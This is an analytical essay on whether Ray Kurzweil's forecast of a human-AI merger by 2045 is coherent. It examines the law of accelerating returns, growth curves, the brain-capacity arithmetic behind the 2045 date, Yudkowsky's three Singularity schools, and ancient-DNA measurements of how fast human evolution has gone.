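# Is Kurzweil's Singularity a coherent forecast? The objection from the pace of evolution

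## Kurzweil's forecast and the objection from pace

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who forecasts that humans will merge with artificial intelligence (AI) by 2045. He calls this merger, and the upheaval around it, the Singularity. He expects microscopic robots in the bloodstream to connect the brain to computers outside the body, so that people think partly with neurons and partly with machines. He also expects human intelligence to grow a million-fold or more. The objection from pace, one of many to his forecast, is that species and cultures have taken many generations to change on that scale, while Kurzweil allows one or two.

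Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* recounts that he built a computer that composed piano music as a schoolboy in the 1960s, and that his later work on pattern recognition led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil explains that most inventions fail because of bad timing. He therefore began to model how fast processors, memory and other components improved, so he could design products for parts that did not exist yet. His long-range forecast grew out of those models.

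### What Kurzweil forecasts

The oldest date in the forecast, 2029, comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil predicted there that a computer would by then pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and has to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. In 2005 he repeated this prediction and added 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He kept to that timetable in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, and newspapers such as La República, in *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), still report these dates as his view.

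Kurzweil expects nanobots to arrive between the two dates. These are robots about the size of a blood cell that engineers would build at the molecular level. They would enter the brain through its capillaries, as Kurzweil told The Guardian in an interview cited in Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. They would then link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that reasoning and language depend on, to artificial neurons in the cloud. Mind Matters' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won’t Happen* (2024) quotes him as placing this step in the 2030s and expecting the machine part of a person's thinking to be far ahead of the biological part ten years later.

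Kurzweil has since moved this middle step later. In the ninth chapter of his 2005 book, much of which Alan reposted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he expected nanobots to be routine in the bloodstream in the 2020s and already "augmenting our mental capabilities". He kept the end date, so the later version leaves about ten years less between the first working nanobots and the completed merger.

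Kurzweil's figures for the size of the change vary more than his date for it. In 2024 he wrote of "millions of times" the computing power that biology provides. For 2045 he has also given a figure of a billion times all human intelligence of the early 2000s. For the end of the century he puts the machine part of human intelligence at "trillions of trillions" of times the unaided kind. These figures have different bases and dates, so they do not strictly contradict one another. But intelligence has no unit comparable to calculations per second, so a million-fold gain in computing power need not be a million-fold gain in intelligence. Kurzweil grants that computer capacity is not the sole determinant of intelligence.

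Kurzweil is clearer about how much progress he expects in the century, which is about 20,000 years' worth at the rate of the year 2000. By the comparison in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), present-day society would then be as remote as Ice Age foragers are now.

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first, physics and chemistry, atoms hold information in their structure. The second is biology, which stores information in DNA. The third is brains, which store it in patterns of neural activity, and the fourth is technology, which stores it in designs for hardware and software. The Singularity begins the fifth epoch, in which human technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation, which Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up. He explains this sequence by the law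 of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools of the next.

Other authors use the word differently. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied "technological singularity" to the runaway change that would follow the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Neither sense requires joining a brain to a computer, so someone who announces that the Singularity has begun may mean Good's or Vinge's event, even if Kurzweil's merger hasn't happened. The LessWrong *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* calls his sense "more vaguely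 defined" than the earlier ones. This is fair because his definition has changed from a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, in 2005, to the merger itself, by 2024.

### The objection and its three readings

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. The merger would change human beings as much as the largest changes in their biological and cultural past did.
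2. Changes of that size have always taken many generations.
3. The forecast allows one or two generations.
4. The coming change has to keep to the pace of the earlier ones.
5. Therefore the merger will not happen by 2045.

Kurzweil would probably not dispute the first premise. According to The New Republic, he sees the merger as the brain's first evolutionary leap since the cerebral cortex began to expand two million years ago. At 25 to 30 years per generation, two million years is about 67,000 to 80,000 generations. The 40 years from 2005 to the Singularity he forecasts for 2045 are only 1.3 to 1.6 generations. Kurzweil counts them as "two full generations", which assumes 20 years per generation. From 2026, only 19 years remain, less than one generation on either count.

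This argument does not seem to belong to any single author. Published critics make several related arguments without counting generations, and their meanings differ enough that the objection must be read in three separate ways.

The objection from pace is correct as a claim about genes. Natural selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals have, so it can hardly rebuild an organ in a single generation. Nobody in the dispute denies this, and Kurzweil himself says that biological intelligence is "effectively of fixed capacity".

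The cultural version of the objection concerns habits, professions, laws and institutions. Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Kurzweil quotes, cites the civil service as an example of a recurring pattern in political history, since it cured the evils of patronage and later became an obstacle to innovation. The science writer Sam Kean makes a similar point in *We Are the Borg*, his review of the 2024 book for The American Scholar. He doubts that people will lose their squeamishness about brain implants by the late 2030s. He adds that however quickly computers handle information, farmers still have to wait for tomatoes to grow and researchers still have to test drugs on living creatures. Those delays are as much physical as cultural, and they bear directly on the merger because it has to take place inside living bodies.

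The remaining reading of the objection is about method. Kurzweil gets 2045 by extending a fitted curve beyond the range of the data, and the slowness of past change is a reason to expect the curve to bend. A critic can therefore reject the date while granting that the merger is possible. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, argues that every real exponential process ends by exhausting or disrupting itself. His example is a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps doubling until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, allows that people may have superintelligent machines and uploaded brains a century from now, but thinks this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

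### Three senses of "coherent"

Whether Kurzweil's forecast is coherent depends on what "coherent" means. In the weakest sense, a forecast is coherent if its parts do not contradict one another. Kurzweil avoids one possible contradiction, between finite and infinite growth, by using "singularity" as a metaphor and stating that rates of change will stay finite.

In a more demanding sense, a forecast is coherent only if its terms are definite enough for someone to check the outcome. The prediction that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029 comes fairly close to this standard, once the parties have agreed on rules and judges, but "Human life will be irreversibly transformed" does not. Bess calls Kurzweil's vision "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", though he is criticizing the idea that the cosmos is heading for a destined end, which is harder to test than a date for a brain-computer merger.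 Even dated predictions can be hard to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the scoring of his earlier ones as "difficult and contentious".

In the strongest sense, a coherent forecast also has evidence behind it. The objection from pace is mainly that the record of past change is evidence against a merger by 2045, not that the idea is contradictory or badly worded. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the past and future processes are of the same kind.

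### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replies that technology continues evolution by faster means, so the pace of genetic change is the wrong measure. The most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while computers roughly double in capacity every year. At those rates, the 19 years from 2026 to 2045 would add about three cubic millimetres of brain matter and multiply computing capacity about half a million times. On his account, merging with machines requires no new genes, because the biological part of the mind stays the same and only the machine part grows.

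The reply succeeds if the objection is about genes. Writing extended human memory without natural selection first having to change the brain. But Kurzweil still needs biological evolution as evidence of acceleration, even though he rejects its speed as a limit. One of his main exhibits is a chart on which the intervals between great events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, shrink along a roughly straight line. His position is consistent only if the events on the chart belong to one process.

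In the chapter that Alan reposts, Kurzweil answers that institutions have always been conservative and that technology accelerated regardless. He says innovators go around them, as internet telephony went around communications regulations, and not everyone has to take part, since early adopters establish new customs while others live as they did before. He adds that a generation of technology once outlasted a human generation and now lasts only a few years. This is good evidence that slow institutions did not stop computers from getting cheaper. It is weaker evidence about brain implants, which require surgery and clinical trials and are harder to stop using than internet telephony.

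Kurzweil answers the charge of mere extrapolation with a comparison from physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas. He argues that the overall price and power of computing are predictable in the same way, even though the fate of a single company or product is not. He accepts that the exponential trend has a limit, but expects the merger to come long before technology reaches it. The comparison with gases assumes that computing follows a similarly reliable law, which is what a critic would want him to show. Physicists have tested the gas laws under a vast range of conditions, but there is only one history of computing against which to test his trend.

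Once Kurzweil sets aside the pace of genetic evolution, his case for 2045 rests on the technology trend. That trend has to be exponential and last another two decades, and cheaper computing has to lead to devices that work inside a living brain. Small differences in the rate of growth matter a good deal. By Kurzweil's own figure, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing around 2024 as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in roughly nineteen years, or one about every sixteen or seventeen months. Another nineteen years at that pace would bring a further factor of about eleven thousand, far short of the half million that yearly doubling would bring.

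### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every unit of time, so its doubling time is fixed. In Kurzweil's example, lily pads that cover just under one per cent of a lake fill it after seven more doublings. Logistic growth, which traces an S-curve, starts out almost the same way, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, as when rabbits arrive in a new country and multiply until food runs short. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1.

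| Years | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Logistic: same start, ceiling of 100 | Hyperbolic: infinite at year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 60 | 64 | 39 | 4 |
| 70 | 128 | 56 | 8 |
| 80 | 256 | 72 | no finite value |

For the first twenty years, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell the exponential curve from the logistic one. By year 80, the exponential is more than three times as high as the logistic.

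Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale an exponential curve is a straight line, a logistic curve bends towards the horizontal, and a hyperbolic curve bends up towards the vertical. An exponential curve has no point at which growth turns explosive, though Kurzweil often speaks of such a stage as the "knee of the curve". Rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent knee, and switching to a logarithmic scale removes it.

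Confusing exponential with hyperbolic growth can make Kurzweil's forecast look more absurd than it is. Kurzweil wrote that twenty years' worth of progress, at the speed of 2000, would take fourteen calendar years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. Bess continues the halving for fifteen rounds and finds that, some 27 years on, a century's worth of change takes about eight hours. He attributes this to exponential growth, but intervals that halve every time add up to a finite total, here 28 years, which is characteristic of hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's stated rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, gives successive intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep shrinking but have no finite total. His "fourteen" and "seven" are loose approximations of that rule, and treating them as a separate halving rule leads to infinite progress in 2028.

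## The theory behind the date: what exponential growth implies

Kurzweil's main answer to the objection from pace is that the pace increases. He argues that earlier changes took many generations because evolution was then at a slower stage. His forecast needs this law of accelerating returns both to explain why change speeds up and to supply a date.

### The law and its equations

Kurzweil set out the law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In addition to the feedback from using each stage's tools to create the next, he describes a second kind. As a process such as computing becomes cheaper, people put more money into it, which adds a second level of exponential growth. Any single method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, and another then replaces it. His example in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* is the vacuum tube.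 Engineers shrank tubes through the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By around 1960, transistors already had a niche market in portable radios.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil turns this description into equations. He writes V for the computing power that a unit of money buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. He makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

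V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so the solution is W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The doubling time is constant and equals 0.693 divided by c₁c₂.

Kurzweil's own data do not fit that result. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the early 2000s. To get a shrinking doubling time he adds an assumption, that the resources N which people devote to computing also grow exponentially, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V:

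dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)], an exponential inside an exponential. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

All the extra acceleration in this model comes from N. If spending on computing levelled off, the equation would go back to ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the whole economy for ever either, so at some point N could rise only as fast as the economy does. Kurzweil assumes the growth of N and does not derive it. (The 2001 essay has a slip here. Its "double exponential" simplifies to exp(kt²), in which the growth rate rises along a straight line. The 2005 version corrects it.)

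Kurzweil also derives the same curve in another way. He supposes that knowledge benefits from a network effect, as the internet does. Each of n users gets a value proportional to log n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. Adding a term of that form gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solution is again a double exponential. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed that a network's value is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to each user. If the added term were W² instead, W would reach infinity at a finite date.

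### When a curve reaches infinity

The general case is dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), where ε is any fixed number. If ε is zero, growth is exponential and x is finite at every date. If ε is above zero, even slightly, and x starts at 1, the solution is x = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(εk). This happens because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and intervals that shrink this way add up to a finite total. In a double exponential the doublings also speed up, but the intervals shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have no finite total, so x never becomes infinite.

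If a quantity starts at 1 and k is set so that ordinary exponential growth, with an exponent of 1, doubles it every ten years, it reaches 1,024 after a century. With the same k and an exponent of 1.1, it reaches about 135,000 after a century and becomes infinite in year 144. With an exponent of 0.9, it reaches only 194 after a century, and each doubling takes longer than the last. After twenty years, the values for exponents of 1.1, 1 and 0.9 are 4.4, 4 and 3.7, which rough data could hardly tell apart.

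Kurzweil works through the explosive case in his appendix and finds that every exponent above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity. He rejects this case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. These reasons are sensible, but they don't follow from the law. His equations give exponential growth only because he makes V exactly proportional to W. He calls this conservative, since separate innovations multiply one another's effects. A critic can just as well suppose that each improvement is harder to find than the last, which would push the exponent below 1. The idea that each stage builds the tools of the next is compatible with all three cases, so Kurzweil needs measurements to show which one holds.

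### "20,000 years of progress"

Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and from this he concludes that this century will bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the same book, he puts the total at about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved.

Counting each decade at the rate of progress it reaches by its end gives roughly the figure of 20,000 years. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, for a total of 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Kurzweil seems to count this way. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of progress for the first ninety calendar years and 20,000 for the full hundred, and this method gives 10,220 for the first ninety.

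However, if the rate rises continuously rather than jumping at the start of each decade, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is about 14,760 years. This correction lowers the headline number by more than a quarter. It does not affect the claim of a thousand-fold increase, because the ratio to the previous century is ten doublings, or 1,024, either way.

The claim about fourteen and then seven years is in the same chapter. The table compares these figures with the times implied by a doubling every decade for each successive twenty years' worth of progress. Bess stopped the halving after fifteen rounds, and the last row continues it without end.

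| How one counts | Progress in the century | First 20 years' worth | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its opening rate | 10,230 years | 15 years | 7.5 years | 5 years |
| Rate rising continuously | 14,760 years | 12.5 years | 6.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20,460 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Kurzweil's figures | about 20,000 years | 14 years | 7 years | not given |
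| Endless halving | infinite by 2028 | 14 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |

None of the three ways of counting produces both of Kurzweil's claims. His figure of 20,000 matches the count that uses closing rates, while his fourteen and seven years fall between the continuous figures and those for opening rates. Bess's reading is natural because the intervals in the first row start by halving exactly, from 15 years to 7.5, although the rule does not keep halving them. Two intervals are too few to distinguish a curve that stays finite from one that reaches infinity.

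On the endless-halving reading, progress in late 2026 is about 23 times as fast as it was in 2000. If the rate instead doubles every decade, it is about 6.4 times as fast. Nobody can check which figure is closer to the truth, because Kurzweil gives no way to measure a year of progress. His evidence for the doubling is a chart of milestones rather than a measured quantity like calculations per second.

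*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a doubling every ten years means growth of 7 per cent a year, and that at this rate the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as all of human history before it. Kurzweil can partly answer this, because he holds that the acceleration has itself been speeding up. Doublings then took longer in the distant past, and past progress adds up to more than a constant rate would imply. This does not help with the recent past, because on his own figures the whole twentieth century amounts to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the 1990s alone would account for roughly half of that. The 1990s brought the World Wide Web, but earlier decades brought antibiotics, aviation, nuclear weapons and the computer, so the claim is hard to accept on any ordinary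 meaning of progress.

### Why an exponential has no knee

If exponential curves had the "knee" that Kurzweil thinks technology is now reaching, a forecaster could tell from the shape of the graph when the upheaval would come.

Exponential curves have no knee. Since exp(k(t + s)) = exp(ks) × exp(kt), moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same factor. The stretch from 2000 to 2050 therefore has exactly the same shape as the stretch from 1950 to 2000, with larger numbers on the vertical axis. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose milestone data Kurzweil used, drew one exponential function on four vertical scales. The apparent knee moved from near time 70 on the first graph to near time 7 on the last. Anyone who draws the curve up to the present and fits it to the page will see a knee shortly before the present, and someone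 doing the same in 1900 would have seen one shortly before 1900.

A double exponential has no date that marks the start of an explosive phase either. Its doublings get faster, so later stretches of the curve differ from earlier ones, but its logarithm is an ordinary exponential, which has no such date.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponential growth. Kurzweil conceded in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that growth is still explosive once the curve reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, though it looks identical on a logarithmic graph.

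This reply is correct but incomplete. A river that rises at a steady rate floods a house when the water reaches the doorstep, although nothing about the rise changes at that moment. But a forecaster then has to know which level matters, and that can't be read off the curve. For the internet, people recognised the level only afterwards. Modis accepts that one can redefine the knee as a level most observers would call high, but objects that this leaves it to their judgement. For computing, Kurzweil can use the capacity of the human brain, which is a better candidate than observers' impressions.

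### Where 2045 comes from

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In the 2005 appendix he uses 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does. He adds that simulating the significant detail in every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each give a total of 10²⁶ for the human race.

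Kurzweil then needs a curve for the price of computing, and the appendix gives a formula that he fitted to twentieth-century machines. In this formula, 1,000 dollars buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. That is a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. If the curve is extended forward, 1,000 dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049.

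Kurzweil derives the date of the Singularity from a related argument in the main text of his book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs that argument step by step.

1. In the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times 1,000 dollars.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains.
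4. Kurzweil does not place the Singularity there, because he thinks this is not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence.
5. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He puts the Singularity in 2045 for that reason.

AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, objects that there is nothing special about a billion. If computing on that scale transforms the world, it is unclear why computing equal to all human brains would not have done so more than ten years earlier. This is a weakness in the threshold reply, because equality with a brain is meaningful independently of the growth curve, while "a billion times all human intelligence" is only a large multiple. A thousand or a million would have served as well and given earlier dates. AI Impacts also points out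 that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the entire existing population of brains, though it expects this to make little difference in practice.

Software is a bigger gap. Kurzweil expects brain research to provide the methods in time. He argues that scanning resolution and databases of brain data double about every year, but AI Impacts notes that he never converts this into a date for the software. None of the five steps mentions a connection between a computer and a living brain either. The argument gives a date for a quantity of computing, but the merger also needs other technologies, which develop at their own rates.

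#### How far errors move the date

Suppose the brain needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so with one doubling a year the date comes ten years later. Kurzweil's formula shortens the delay to about six years, because doublings take only about eight months by the late 2040s. Kurzweil is right that even a very large error in the brain estimate moves the date only modestly. The error could go either way, since his 2006 reply gives a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

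An error in the growth rate matters more, because it affects every doubling. The table projects three growth rates from the formula's value for 2000. The slowest, one doubling every 16.5 months, is about the pace in Kurzweil's own figures for 2005 to 2024.

| Growth of computing per dollar after 2000 | One brain for 1,000 dollars | Human race for 1,000 dollars | Human race, if a brain needs 10¹⁹ |
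|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2049 | 2055 |
| Doubling every year | 2022 | 2055 | 2065 |
| Doubling every 16.5 months | 2030 | 2076 | 2090 |

The three rates give dates within eight years of one another for a single brain, but they differ by 27 years for the human race, the level that Kurzweil's argument for 2045 requires. His date therefore depends heavily on doublings that keep getting faster.

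So far, computing per dollar seems to have grown more slowly than Kurzweil's formula implies. The formula implies growth of about 480,000-fold between 2005 and 2024, but Kurzweil now gives a figure of about 11,200-fold. Within two decades of its publication, the formula was too high by a factor of more than forty. This compares only two end points, and choosing different machines would change the result somewhat, but that choice is unlikely to explain so large a gap. At the slower pace, computing would still grow exponentially and would pass his threshold in the 2070s, about two generations from now.

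### Yudkowsky's three schools

These calculations all assume that the trend continues unchanged after machines become as intelligent as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned this assumption in an essay that distinguishes three schools of thought on what "Singularity" means. Each school has a modest core claim and a bolder one.

- Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to predict when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive.
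- Event Horizon is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future.
- Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence which improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away to superintelligence before physical limits stop it, and not necessarily along a smooth exponential.

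Yudkowsky finds that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Good and Vinge.

Kurzweil's forecast conflicts with Good's argument within Kurzweil's own timetable. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to the last sixteen years before 2045. For those years, Kurzweil extends a trend that engineers with ordinary brains produced. His equations hold constant the number c₂, which sets how fast a given amount of computing yields new knowledge, but Good's argument implies that c₂ would rise once machines did the inventing.

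Kurzweil himself describes such a rise. In the 2001 essay he imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. In a question-and-answer text about the 2005 book, he says that machines will redesign themselves in ever quicker cycles and that this "will mark the Singularity". So he describes Good's explosion but dates it from a curve that leaves it out. If Good is right and machines reach human level in 2029, the explosion will probably come before 2045. This undermines the precision of Kurzweil's date, but it doesn't support the objection from pace, which is that the date is too early.

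The two views are compatible if the feedback loop closes gradually. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development, by improving software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest time lags, because it requires only training new models, while chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories. If the loops closed one after another over many years, growth would speed up without a sudden break, and a smooth curve might remain a fair approximation for some time. Yudkowsky later recast Good's idea as an open question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in its own improvement. This is largely the question of whether the exponent described above is greater than 1.

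Kurzweil conflicts less sharply with Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of "a throwing away of all the previous rules". In its strong form, Vinge's view rules out any forecast beyond that point. Kurzweil answers that seeing past the event horizon is difficult but not impossible. He has a point, because someone who cannot predict a single move of a strong chess program can still predict that it will beat a beginner. Predicting how many moves it will need is much harder, and forecasting a specific date such as 2045 is closer to that.

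## How fast biological evolution goes

If the objection from pace is about genes, a short calculation gives the most that selection could achieve in one or two generations. Biologists have also measured how fast species actually changed, using living populations, fossils and, more recently, ancient human DNA.

### The most that selection could do by 2045

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

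R = h²S

R, the response, is how much the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the difference between the trait's average among the individuals who become parents and its average in their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited genetic differences whose effects add up. With a heritability of 0.5, children on average inherit half of their parents' advantage.

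For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the top 10 per cent average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around the mean. If no one else had children, and heritability was 0.5, the mean would rise by 0.5 × 1.755, or about 0.88 standard deviations, in one generation. After two generations, it would be about 1.76 standard deviations higher, so the average grandchild would match someone at the 96th percentile of the original population. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, that is a rise of about 26 points.

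No human society is likely to do this. Nine people in ten would have to stay childless, and each remaining couple would need twenty children to keep the population from shrinking. If only the top 1 per cent became parents and heritability were 1, the gain would be 2.67 standard deviations per generation, but each couple would need two hundred children. Even these figures overstate the gain from selection, because strong selection uses up some of the genetic variation it needs. The first generation of children would still be in their teens in 2045.

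### Measured rates in human beings

Biologists express such rates in haldanes. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation, so the breeding programme above would run at 0.88 haldanes. An older unit, the darwin, measures proportional change per million years. In *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) consider the haldane more relevant to the genetic limits on change, because it measures change relative to the variation available to selection.

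Natural selection in humans has been far slower than this imaginary programme. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* gives the usual reasons: human generations are long, populations were small for most of the past, and a new beneficial mutation starts out rare and spreads slowly at first. Mixing between separate populations can speed up adaptation by bringing in useful variants that are already common.

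Lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, is a well-known example of fast human evolution. *A Map of Recent Positive Selection in the Human Genome* lists the lactase gene among those with signs of very strong recent selection, in this case in response to dairy farming. It dates the beginnings of agriculture to between 10,000 and 12,000 years ago, so even this change had up to 400 generations to occur.

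David Reich's laboratory at Harvard has since measured selection directly in ancient DNA. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for alleles (alternative versions of a stretch of DNA) that had become steadily more or less common. Migration can also change how common an allele is, so at each site they tested whether people's relatedness to everyone else and the date when they lived together predicted their alleles better than relatedness alone. They found 479 places in the genome with a probability of selection above 99 per cent.

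One of the fastest changes was in an allele that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease. Its share of gene copies rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. At the study's 29 years per generation, it gained an average of 0.15 percentage points in each of about 138 generations.

Akbari and colleagues also added up the effects of many alleles to get genetic scores, which predict traits in people living today, and tracked the average score over time. The last column of the table converts their results into generations.

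| Genetic score for | Change in 10,000 years, in standard deviations | Generations needed for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 | 190 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 | 330 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 | 470 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | 470 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | 550 |

Even the score for lighter skin moved by about 0.005 standard deviations per generation, so the imaginary breeding programme would be about 170 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because a genetic score captures only part of what makes people differ, and a standard deviation of the score is not a standard deviation of the trait.

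The results for intelligence and schooling need more care than the rest. Nobody in a society without writing took a test or went to school, so selection must have acted on something else that the same alleles affect. Akbari and colleagues could not determine what, and they found no trend in the score for brain volume. Most of the increase in the intelligence and schooling scores happened more than 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland selection has lowered the schooling score over the past century. The data therefore do not support the idea of a slow rise in human intelligence that continues into the future.

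There is some evidence that human evolution sped up. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Akbari and colleagues think this may be due to new diets, larger populations or life alongside domesticated animals. This fits Kurzweil's general idea that technology can speed up later change. But even at the faster pace, a trait took hundreds of generations to shift by one standard deviation.

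The number of genes that selection affected is less certain than its slow pace. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world with other methods and found 31 clear signals rather than hundreds. Akbari and colleagues checked 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had reported, and only 18 met their standard. A longer or shorter list would make little difference to the objection from pace, because no plausible correction would reduce the time selection took from hundreds of generations to two.

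### Why there is no usual pace

Biologists have no typical rate of evolution, because the rates they measure fall as the interval they measure over gets longer. Someone who says that the merger is too fast for evolution seems to need such a rate for comparison.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. The table shows rates for three invented traits that each change by 0.1 standard deviations in the first generation and then behave differently. The rates are in haldanes, the net change in standard deviations divided by the number of generations.

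| Behaviour of the trait | Over 1 generation | Over 100 generations | Over 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change in one direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random walk | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Fluctuation around a fixed value | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

In a random walk, many steps cancel out, so the typical net change grows only with the square root of time. In a fluctuation around a fixed value, the net change stops growing, so dividing it by a longer time gives a smaller rate. Evolution does not slow down from one generation to the next in either case.

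In 1983, as Harmon and colleagues recount, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared rates of evolution from laboratory experiments, living populations and fossils, over intervals that differed by seven orders of magnitude, and found the highest rates over the shortest intervals. In 2001 Michael Kinnison and Andrew Hendry added newer measurements from living populations. They confirmed the pattern and concluded from randomisation tests that it was stronger than estimation errors would produce.

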